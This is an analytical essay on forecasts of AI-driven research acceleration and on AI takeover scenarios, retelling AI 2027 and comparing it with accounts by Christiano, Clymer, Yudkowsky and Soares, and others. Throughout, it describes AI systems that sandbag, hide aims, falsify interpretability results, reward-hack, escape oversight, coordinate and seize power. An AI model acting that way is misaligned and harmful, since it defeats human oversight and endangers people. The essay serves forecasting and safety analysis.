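Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure. In informal polls, users of the strongest internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported for an earlier model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and one person's speed does not carry over to a whole company.

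The figures of 12 and 2 can both be right. If AI made just over half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest as it was, the company would move twice as fast. Even if AI did that part instantly, the company would move only 2.2 times as fast. To go much faster, AI would have to speed up the rest of the work too, such as deciding which experiments to run and waiting for their results.

METR had its own reasons to distrust what people say about their productivity. In a randomised trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, yet believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a later attempt to measure the effect of newer tools had problems because developers withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. A survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in METR's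 *Featured Research*, found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and METR doubted the size of that gain as well.

The assessment found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR's staff said they were not confident in this conclusion, and that their view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project. They also found that AI was mainly helping Anthropic's researchers and was not yet making major contributions by itself. The formula, by contrast, assumes that AI does all the research.

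Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR conceded that the public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of the conclusions matched his own. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he defended the cuts, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

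### Whether the speed-up comes from the loop

Anthropic had published lower figures before METR did. It wrote in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In September, Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the technical document for its model Opus 5.5, as thezvi notes. These figures are close, and METR's range covers all of them.

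The difference matters mainly because Anthropic had made a large acceleration one of its warning thresholds. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Part of the gap comes from unreleased models. Using only released models, one can still argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. When analysts add the newer internal models, the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9, and a single jump fits the data less well. This conclusion rests on few data points and could change again with the next model.

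In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that Anthropic has sped up but doubts that this is strong evidence of a feedback loop. He argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors. A company that starts behind can improve quickly by doing what others have shown to work, and its pace drops when it reaches the front. METR acknowledges a similar limitation in its own work, that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better.

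Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which suggests that much of the speed-up came from faster growth in money and other resources but does not settle how large AI's share was. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth only in training compute, not in staff, computing power for experiments or spending on data.

Acceleration can also come from a new training method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to past results on four measures of AI ability and tests how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributes to reasoning models, systems trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025 and already includes the first of these models, so their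 arrival alone cannot explain a doubling since then, although later improvements to the method might explain some of it.

Naam's main objection is that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark scores suggest. OpenAI and Google have published figures on the length of tasks AI completes inside their companies, measured by how long a person would need. At an 80% success rate, he estimates the length at about nine minutes for Google and, after adjustments in AI's favour, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates from benchmark scores are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI.

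If the task length at OpenAI kept doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap would close in about 20 months, so the gap would delay a takeoff but not prevent it. But Naam reports that task length there grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. If that continues, the gap will widen.

A short task length is compatible with METR's finding, because a researcher who hands AI dozens of ten-minute jobs a day and corrects the failures can work much faster, even though AI could not do a week's research alone. But the formula for the software loop applies to a stage when AI does the research without such help, and Naam's figures suggest that this stage is further off than the benchmarks imply.

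METR also said its estimate could be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, more automation could speed up progress again, and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Even if the figure of two were certain, that would not be enough to determine *r*. If *r* were 0.7, good AI assistants could still double the pace of research once, but progress would then slow again on a fixed stock of chips. A pace that kept rising as software improved, without matching increases in chips or staff, would be evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

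### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's findings changed some forecasts within days. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, had judged that progress was running at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace and had moved the likely arrival of human-level AI later, to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In November the group calculated that, if METR was right, AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo, a member of the group, had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one on the benchmarks.

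All the forecasters in the group now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, meaning an AI system that an AI company would rather rely on than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. One of them, Eli Lifland, previously had a median of about 2030. The group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Its forecast of a superhuman researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The group said METR's report influenced its change of view more than any other single factor, so the forecast shares the report's uncertainty and gaps in evidence.

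thezvi called the direction of the update correct but put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slowed development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation, since a small change in how fast an exponential process accelerates can move the date of its later stages a long way. The table of doublings behaves in the same way. With a first doubling of 4 months, moving *r* from 1.2 to 1 lengthens the time for ten doublings from 25 months to 40.

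Naam argues for a later date on the grounds that forecasters should start from what AI does inside companies rather than from benchmarks. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended the trend in Anthropic's data on the share of its research that AI leads. He projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automate it by the end of that year. His method assumes that AI will take over the last parts of research as readily as it did the earlier ones. The last parts need judgement about what to try next, which AI Futures and others see as the main thing people still contribute.

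OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, according to *2027* on the personal blog therandomarchivist, OpenAI rated a model called Astra 6.2 as High for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, High meant that a model helped each researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. METR found this kind of assistance at Anthropic.

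The next level up, Critical, was closer to the self-sustaining loop in the formula. A model could reach Critical by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

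## AI 2027 month by month

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project calculated that AI was speeding up research ahead of the project's own schedule. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, starting in mid-2025. The story splits into two endings in autumn 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI system that may be working against OpenBrain. If the committee keeps using it, AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. If the committee slows down, humans stay in control, but only a small group of them decides what the AI does.

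### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

OpenBrain deliberately sets off the software feedback loop by training AI systems that are especially good at AI research. AI 2027 tracks the effect with a *progress multiplier*, which covers only better algorithms. If the multiplier is 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. AI 2027 estimates that better algorithms make up about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall AI progress only about five times as fast.

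| Date | Stage | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 automates much routine coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches top experts at building and running experiments | 3 |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | not given |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers | 4 |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | The White House realises how fast research is moving | 25 |
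| September 2027 | Agent-4 outperforms every human AI researcher | 50 |

The multiplier takes about a year to rise from 1.5 to 3, then eight months to rise from 3 to 50. During 2027, a new stage arrives every one to three months.

In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much programming as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Research speeds up only fourfold, because experiments still need chips and each extra programmer adds less than the last. Research speeds up further once OpenBrain trains Agent-3 in other research skills, such as choosing which experiments to run.

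Because of the theft in February, OpenBrain has a close rival, DeepCent, when it later has to decide whether to stop. In AI 2027, the thieves use an employee's administrator access to copy the model in under two hours, taking about 4% of it from each of about 25 servers. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in return, but they do little damage. DeepCent has far fewer chips and does research at half OpenBrain's pace, yet in August it is only two months behind.

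Few people outside OpenBrain know how far its models have come. The company keeps Agent-2 to itself, partly because it might be able to escape and copy itself to other computers. In July it sells the public a cheaper version of Agent-3, four months after it began using the full model. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October.

The misalignment also develops in stages. OpenBrain's training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and it can check a model's honesty only where the right answer is easy to verify. Agent-3 flatters its users and sometimes invents data. It does so less often as honesty training continues, but the safety team can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. After much more training of the same kind, Agent-4 ends up with drives to do AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down, and it treats the company's rules as obstacles.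 Researchers can no longer read its reasoning because, starting with Agent-3, the models reason in long lists of numbers instead of English.

### The memo, the leak and the vote

In tests in September 2027, Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, and the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the original had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Detectors that look for patterns inside the model also suggest that it often reasons about deception and takeover when its work doesn't call for it. Neither result is proof, because the detectors give false alarms and AI models often behave strangely for reasons nobody can find.

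The safety team writes a memo asking OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and build a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. By then Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily business, including its cybersecurity.

In October someone leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House, which also worries that OpenBrain has become too powerful, sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Some researchers tell the committee that continuing to trust Agent-4 carries a serious risk of an AI takeover. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. The chief executive proposes a compromise of extra safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

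At a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. If it stopped for a month, it would lose more than four years' worth. The committee therefore sees a two-month lead as enormous but easy to lose.

The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so the endings differ by the votes of two of its ten members. It votes within a few weeks of the leak and at most two months after the first strong evidence against Agent-4. In the race ending, AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. That is at most four months after the memo, in a story that takes five years to reach the deaths of 2030.

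A four-month response window is close to the shortest that still counts as an intermediate tempo. The window would be about eight months if counted from April 2027, when Agent-3 is inventing data, or about two years if counted from late 2025, when Agent-1 hides a failure in a staged demonstration. But OpenBrain's staff see little reason for alarm either time. The takeoff lasts nine months, from an AI that outperforms the best programmers in March 2027 to one far better than humans at every kind of mental work in December.

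### The race ending, and why the AI waits

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 is now more careful. It designs its successor, Agent-5, around a single goal: to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November. One tool that Agent-5 builds for inspecting AI models works correctly in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own reasoning is harmless. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses because the United States is winning.

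By December, senior officials spend hours a day consulting Agent-5. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but humans could probably still switch it off, and they have nuclear weapons and control of the physical world. Because Agent-5's ambitions extend to other planets and stars, waiting a few years would forfeit only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually have, while it could lose everything in a failed coup. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explains that the AIs are not in a hurry because they first want to be almost certain that they could survive without people.

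The AIs therefore need machines to do the work that people do. In 2028 Agent-5 warns the American military about new Chinese weapons, and the Chinese AI gives its government a similar warning. Both countries create special zones where AI runs the factories with little regulation. At first, human workers build these factories to the AI's instructions. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month, and the robot economy doubles in less than a year.

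In 2029 the two governments agree to replace their AI systems with a joint one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. The old AI systems design it, and it keeps their goals. By early 2030 its factories have filled the zones. For about three months it builds around human settlements, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The deaths come about two years and eight months after the vote. People have lost control for nearly all of that time, but life seems to be improving. Diseases disappear, incomes rise, and people trust the AI more with each week that passes without an attack. They mock the early critics of AI because the disasters those critics predicted have not happened.

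Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that the AI would be so patient. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), he expects a system like Agent-4 to escape from its data centres and set up a dead man's switch, because otherwise it would have to trust the government never to use its off switch. He adds that it could have learned from reading *AI 2027* that a committee might vote to shut it down. If people noticed the escape, it would also be a clearer warning than anything in the race ending. Harms still thinks that by the end of 2027 or early 2028 it would be too late to stop AI, because humans would not coordinate well enough.

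### What changes if the committee slows down

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory that its half a million copies had used to exchange information. The copies now have to write to each other in English, which weaker models can monitor. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, giving it five times as much alignment expertise as before.

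The researchers question older, isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past work, and the copies' answers contradict each other. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had learned to understand the inner workings of AI models and had hidden this so that it could align its successor with itself. OpenBrain finally shuts Agent-4 down.

The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English, and OpenBrain does not train it to make that reasoning look good. It is still misaligned, but people can read its plans, so it can't get far with a plot. Researchers then try many training methods, read how each model reasons and discard the methods that produce the wrong goals. In January 2028 this produces Safer-2, which is aligned. AI 2027 suggests this approach could work because researchers can see each failure before anyone relies on the model.

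Making the AI safer slows OpenBrain down. Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20, compared with the 70 Agent-4 had reached, and by December DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain recovers because the president has used the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to close the five leading rival American projects and sell OpenBrain most of their chips. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, compared with about 10% for DeepCent.

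| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 | OpenBrain uses Safer-1 and takes over rivals' chips |
| December 2027 | Officials come to depend on Agent-5 | DeepCent catches up; talks with China produce nothing |
| January to June 2028 | Agent-5 reaches the public and spreads through the military | Safer-2, Safer-3 and the superintelligent Safer-4 arrive |
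| July to December 2028 | Robot factories expand rapidly | The two countries agree a treaty and start replacing their chips |
| 2029 | Consensus-1 replaces both countries' AIs | Robots become common and poverty largely disappears |
| 2030 | AI kills almost all humans | A coup ends Communist Party rule in China, and a world government forms under American control |

The dangers of the race ending persist in the slowdown ending. In February 2028 the multiplier is 200 for OpenBrain and 150 for DeepCent, and both countries build robot factories and weapons. When Safer-4 arrives in April, nobody can be sure it is aligned, because AI systems wrote most of the tests. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is so close behind. China's system, DeepCent-2, is misaligned and secretly betrays its government to Safer-4 in return for a share of the resources in space.

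### How much luck the good ending needs

Harms accepts the race ending as realistic but says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". He expects Agent-4 to escape and doubts that the American and Chinese leaders would take misalignment as seriously as they do in that ending. He thinks they would treat it like managing a difficult employee and ask for better supervision. He argues that if one country went back to weaker models, the other would overtake it, and if both stopped, people who wanted faster progress would take the models to other countries. He also expects both governments to continue the research in secret after signing a treaty.

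His technical objection is that if researchers look for an aligned model by repeatedly choosing training methods whose models appear safe, they may end up with a model that is good at appearing safe. Reading the model's reasoning helps only while that reasoning is honest, and repeated selection could make it less honest.

In the AXRP interview, Lifland largely concedes that humanity gets luckier in the slowdown ending than it should expect to. He and his co-authors tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. They could not make the politics believable, because it was very hard to imagine rivals waiting for a long pause. They kept the slowdown ending to show what success might look like and to avoid seeming certain of disaster. AI 2027 also says that it does not recommend the choices made in either ending.

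His answer makes the slowdown ending weak evidence that a pause of a few months would be enough. The failed attempts to write a safer version are also weak evidence about whether a long pause is possible, since they depended on what a few authors found plausible. But even in the hopeful version, the researchers in April 2028 cannot check whether the most powerful system is safe.

In a response, a reader who signs as Gatlen questions the race ending, arguing that Agent-4 might fear that Agent-5 would not share its goals, just as humans should have feared Agent-4, and might not build Agent-5 without strong guarantees. In the story, Agent-4 holds back research that would lead to its replacement, but it solves the alignment problem within weeks. If that took longer, Agent-4 might slow the takeoff itself, and humans would have more time to find out what it was doing.

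### How the authors chose their dates

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story in order, asking at each point what would happen next, and started over several times. They say they did not aim for any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first and added the slowdown ending later. About 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments, informed the story, and more than 100 people gave feedback.

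One reason to take *AI 2027* seriously is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a shorter scenario that Kokotajlo published in August 2021. In it, he predicted sweeping controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader in 2025 could have mistaken the scenario for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. But Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, is also an author of *AI 2027* and rewrote it to make it more readable.

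Choosing the most plausible next step each time makes a scenario run too smoothly. Lifland gives the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always chooses the likelier outcome will never include it, even though it has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027. Harms thinks such surprises would mostly cause delay, since a war or strict regulation can slow AI down more than a breakthrough can speed it up.

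The year in the title is earlier than the authors' own central estimates because it was the single year they considered most likely for human-level AI. A most likely year can come well before the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. If 2027 has a 15% chance and every later year has a smaller one, the total might not reach 50% until the 2030s. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In January 2026 their medians were December 2030 and January 2035. Several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. The group's forecasts moved earlier again in November 2026.

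The length of the takeoff was as uncertain as its date. AI 2027 said that the progress it placed in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

AI 2027 has an accompanying statistical model of when AI would outperform the best programmers. One version extends the trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, a length that had lately been doubling every four months. At that rate, an AI that could do one-hour tasks in April 2025 would manage tasks of about 54 hours in March 2027. In the scenario, AI can by then do tasks that take a skilled person years, so the doubling time has to keep shrinking.

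A pseudonymous critic who examined the model in 2025 found errors and argued that its structure built in the authors' assumptions. The objection matters most for the accelerating trend, in which each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last. As in the software loop, these doublings add up to a finite time, so the model would forecast unlimited ability by a fixed date. The authors paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes but said that superhuman programmers by 2027 remained a serious possibility. In July 2025 they moved the model's median date later by a year and a half, and in December they replaced a misleading curve on the scenario's website.

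Correcting the model did not change the story, because the story's dates had not come from the model. Lifland says that the forecasts of computing power went straight into the story. The forecasts of when AI would reach each level mostly explained the authors' reasoning afterwards, since moving the takeoff to 2028 would have required a lot of rewriting. The model's errors therefore matter little to the plot, but the model also gives little independent support for the dates.

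### The grade for 2025

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, compared the first months of the scenario with events and estimated that AI was progressing at 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure covers only the predictions the group could put numbers on. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The group got 65% by averaging by category, which it preferred because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%.

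The predictions varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that by the middle of 2025 AI would solve 85% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, but the best model solved 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The leading American companies were at most about two months apart, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain began with a lead of three to nine months. A smaller lead would make the committee's choice harder, because even a short pause could let another American company take the lead.

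The grade for the length of programming tasks AI can complete depends on which curve is the standard. Progress ran at 104% of the pace in a central run of the authors' model, but at 66% of the pace on the curve they had originally published by mistake. AI's contribution to research also scored badly, mainly because AI 2027 overestimated it at the start, before its authors had seen METR's trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog called this grade arguably too harsh, since AI's contribution had grown a good deal during the year.

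At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 and doubled its length from one year to two. If every interval in the scenario also doubled, the four months between the memo and the end of December would become eight. A later re-evaluation, in 2026, put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which would shorten the delay.

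AI 2027 was graded by its own writers, though they published each prediction and its result. The grades stop at the end of 2025, more than a year before the theft of Agent-2 and almost two years before the vote. Accurate predictions about revenue or programming tests don't show whether training would produce something like Agent-4, or whether a committee would have only a few weeks to deal with it.

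## How other forecast narratives time the same stages

One small team wrote *AI 2027*, so its stages might reflect that team's habits of thought. Other writers' accounts of AI takeover involve different companies, weapons and timelines, but in most of them AI systems hide their aims, gain computers and allies, and act openly only when people can no longer stop them. The accounts differ much more on when anyone outside the AI company would notice.

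### Christiano's snowball

Christiano devoted his second Hinton Lecture, in November 2026, to how a takeover could unfold. His account begins with training, where developers reward models for high scores and some models learn that cheating is the quickest way to get them and that hiding it avoids a penalty. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports that he asked what would happen if the same failure occurred in the AI systems of 2028. Those systems might see humans as the main obstacle, because they can notice the cheating and undo it. The systems would then prefer people to be distracted, or to depend on systems that the AIs had already hacked.

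From there, AI systems take control of the company that runs them, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies. Each step brings money, computers or helpers that make the next one easier. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) summarises the version Christiano gave in his podcast interview with Patel. In that version, agents inside a company gain control of it and copy themselves outside it, and billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the American government.

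Christiano thinks AI systems would have several advantages in such a conflict. According to BetaKit, he said they can already carry out complex cyberattacks, and that stronger ones could also manipulate people, create new weapons and take over robots. People would have to agree to switch the AIs off, and the AIs could disrupt that effort. Any company or country that gave up its AI systems would also be vulnerable to others that kept theirs.

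He does not date these steps, but he has estimated the timing of what comes before them. In September, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. The six months after that might bring more algorithmic progress than the almost ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared. He believes this would produce superintelligent systems, and he expects people to lose control of them permanently unless alignment is much more robust by then.

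By these figures, if full automation took six months from September 2026 and control failed six months later, the loss would come in September 2027. That is ten months after the lecture, within the 6 to 12 months in which Christiano sees meaningful risk. If automation took 18 months, as OpenAI has predicted it might, control would fail in September 2028. If it took three years, control would fail in March 2030, slightly beyond the three years for which he calls the risk high.

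Christiano's estimates of the risk rose during the autumn. In September he put it at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. In mid-November he told Patel that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him on the two developments that changed his mind about speed: AI's performance in mathematics and computer science, and the findings by Anthropic and METR on the pace of progress.

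Christiano also told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. That figure can't be combined with the 10% to estimate how often superintelligence would lead to a takeover, because the 10% allows for developers slowing down. In his first lecture, Christiano put the chance of a takeover at something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. El Diario de Sonora left out that condition and reported the coin flip as his estimate for the next few years.

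The step from a compromised company to a compromised world is the least certain. thezvi accepts that a compromise could snowball this way but suspects that many people do not. He lists several ways it could stop. An AI might get its high score and have no use for the computers it had seized, or decide that going further was too risky. People might also notice while the damage was still small enough to repair. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got control of their own scoring, so we cannot tell from the incident whether stronger systems would have sought more.

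AI agents can break into a server in hours, but buying companies and winning over politicians takes longer because it depends on contracts, meetings and votes. If the AIs needed human allies before they could defeat a government, the snowball would probably take months even if the AIs thought very quickly.

### Rivals a month apart

A race for control could have more than one winner. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which AIs belonging to several companies compete for control, with rivals only about a month behind the leader. In *AI 2027*, the nearest rival is two months behind when research is speeding up most.

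How much a one-month lead matters depends on how fast research is moving. With the progress multipliers from *AI 2027*, a month's lead in March 2027 equals four months of ordinary algorithmic progress, and the rival's system would be nearly as good as the leader's. In September 2027, the same lead equals more than four years of progress. If the lead stayed at one month, the companies would therefore start nearly equal and end far apart, unless they copied or stole each other's methods fast enough to prevent it.

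Close rivals could make an AI act sooner. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* can wait years because it has time to arrange a deal with its Chinese counterpart. An AI that expected a competitor's system to overtake it within a month would have a reason to attempt a takeover before it was ready. Such an attempt would be more likely to fail in public, giving people a clear warning that they would not get from a patient AI.

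The AIs might also cooperate. Some safety plans rely on AI systems to police one another, but Carl Shulman argued to Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that if all of the systems would welcome a takeover, they could wait for a chance to act at the same moment, and then none would interrupt the others.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that the natural factions would be all the copies of one company's model against all the copies of another's. Three to ten companies might be able to train the largest models, and every copy of one company's model would probably have much the same values because the copies come from the same training run. The factions might make agreements with each other, as countries make treaties, without involving humans. Kokotajlo thought that deliberately giving AIs more varied values might help a little, but he was not enthusiastic.

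The same post describes an amnesty for misaligned AIs. A government or company would promise that any AI that confessed to being misaligned would get a reasonable amount of what it wanted, such as its own data centre. An AI that could conquer the world alone would refuse, but an early system that could only hope to join a faction later might accept. Researchers could then question it, recall other copies of the model and look for what had gone wrong in training. The earlier warning would lengthen the response window. Kokotajlo's main concern was whether humans would keep their promise.

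### Clymer's two years and Sable's one night

In *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, the AI takeover takes two years. Joshua Clymer, a technical AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, published the story in early 2025, a few weeks before *AI 2027* came out. A fictional company, OpenEye, builds a system called U3 that hides its aims, undermines the company's security and spreads to outside computers. U3 then provokes a war between the United States and China and releases pathogens. Some people survive, living in domes under its control.

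War partly replaces the robot factories of *AI 2027* here. U3 turns people's existing weapons and rivalries against them, so it can begin the visible part of its plan with far fewer machines. It still needs a way to maintain its chips and power supply afterwards.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, tell the story of an AI called Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company, Galvanic, runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems. During the run, Sable realizes that it has aims the company would not approve of and conceals them. It later escapes to other computers, obtains money and persuades people to work for it. A virus it helped create spreads around the world and causes cancer. People need AI to find treatments, so they give it more computers.

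Only the decision happens overnight in Sable's story, which is often mistaken for an overnight takeover. Sable depends on power stations, chip plants and human workers, so it cannot kill everyone at once without endangering itself. It also delays building a more intelligent successor because it cannot yet be sure that the successor would share its aims. Gatlen raised the same difficulty about Agent-4. Even a story by the best-known advocates of a fast takeoff therefore contains a long middle period, although the public is unaware of any threat for most of it.

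### A takeover without a revolt

In the slower scenarios in Astral Codex Ten, which follow Davidson's model, humans could lose control without any AI rebelling. As AI systems take over more of the economy, people may also give them control of the armed forces because rival countries have done so. Some people may know the systems are misaligned and use them anyway, as medieval lords used serfs who did not love them.

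For part of this period, humans could do enough damage in a fight to deter the AIs from attacking. This deterrent weakens as AIs grow in number, wealth and technical skill, and in the post's forecast it ends at around the time AI moves far beyond human ability. The loss of control has no exact date because it happens over months, as fighting the AIs becomes less and less likely to succeed.

The post also allows for outcomes in which people survive. Many AI factions with different aims might find it useful to keep property law and some form of government. Humans might then be poor and have little power but still be protected by law, a position the post compares to that of Native Americans in the United States today. Kokotajlo gave something like this about a 5% chance of working.

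Some narratives make the transition much longer. *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, by L Rudolf L, spreads its changes over fifteen years. Kokotajlo has since described a deliberately slow path, in an interview recorded in July 2026 for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). In that plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and even so only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan is a proposal for avoiding a loss of control, but it shows that an author who thinks the technology would allow a takeoff within a year can still write a ten-year story if he assumes governments choose to slow down.

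### The stages side by side

In the table, "stated" means the writers give the date or length. "Inferred" means the date or length follows from their other figures, or that choosing which event belongs in the column took some judgement. A dash means there is no figure to compare. The two rows for Christiano assume that AI research becomes fully automated 6 and 18 months after his September statement.

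| Narrative | AI does most or all AI research | First clear warning | Ability to stop lost | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | June 2027 (stated) | September 2027, 3 months later (inferred) | December 2027, 3 months after the warning (stated) | Mid-2030, about 30 months after the loss (stated) |
| Christiano, 6 months to automation | March 2027 (inferred) | July 2026, 8 months earlier (inferred) | September 2027, 14 months after the warning (inferred) | During the takeover or shortly after (stated) |
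| Christiano, 18 months to automation | March 2028 (stated, as OpenAI's forecast) | July 2026, 20 months earlier (inferred) | September 2028, 26 months after the warning (inferred) | During the takeover or shortly after (stated) |
| Clymer | – | – | Within 24 months of the story's start (stated) | – |
| Sable | After the escape (inferred) | None in time (inferred) | Soon after the first night (inferred) | An epidemic, after the escape (stated) |
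| Astral Codex Ten | Gradually, during a takeoff of 36 to 48 months (stated) | Several during the takeoff (stated) | By the end of the takeoff (inferred) | Possibly none (inferred) |

The narratives differ most in how they order the first two stages. In *AI 2027*, AI already does most of the research when the safety team finds strong evidence against Agent-4. In Christiano's account, the warning comes 8 to 20 months before AI takes over the research, because the attack on Hugging Face has already happened. That gives people more time to act, while the systems are still weak enough to switch off.

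Part of this difference comes from what counts as a warning. The response window in *AI 2027* would also be about two years long if it started with Agent-1's staged demonstration in late 2025. Conversely, if the July 2026 attack does not count because governments did not treat it as a sign of a coming takeover, Christiano's window has not opened yet and might turn out as short as the one in *AI 2027*.

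Secrecy shortens the window without changing how fast AI improves. Sable's developers and the public learn too late because Sable hides, while OpenBrain's staff learn in September and the public in October, through a leak. Without the leak, the window in *AI 2027* would still exist, but only a few dozen people could use it. In the slower scenarios, the AI systems work in offices and ministries, so many people can see them fail. But many of those people also come to depend on the systems, which may make the extra time harder to use.

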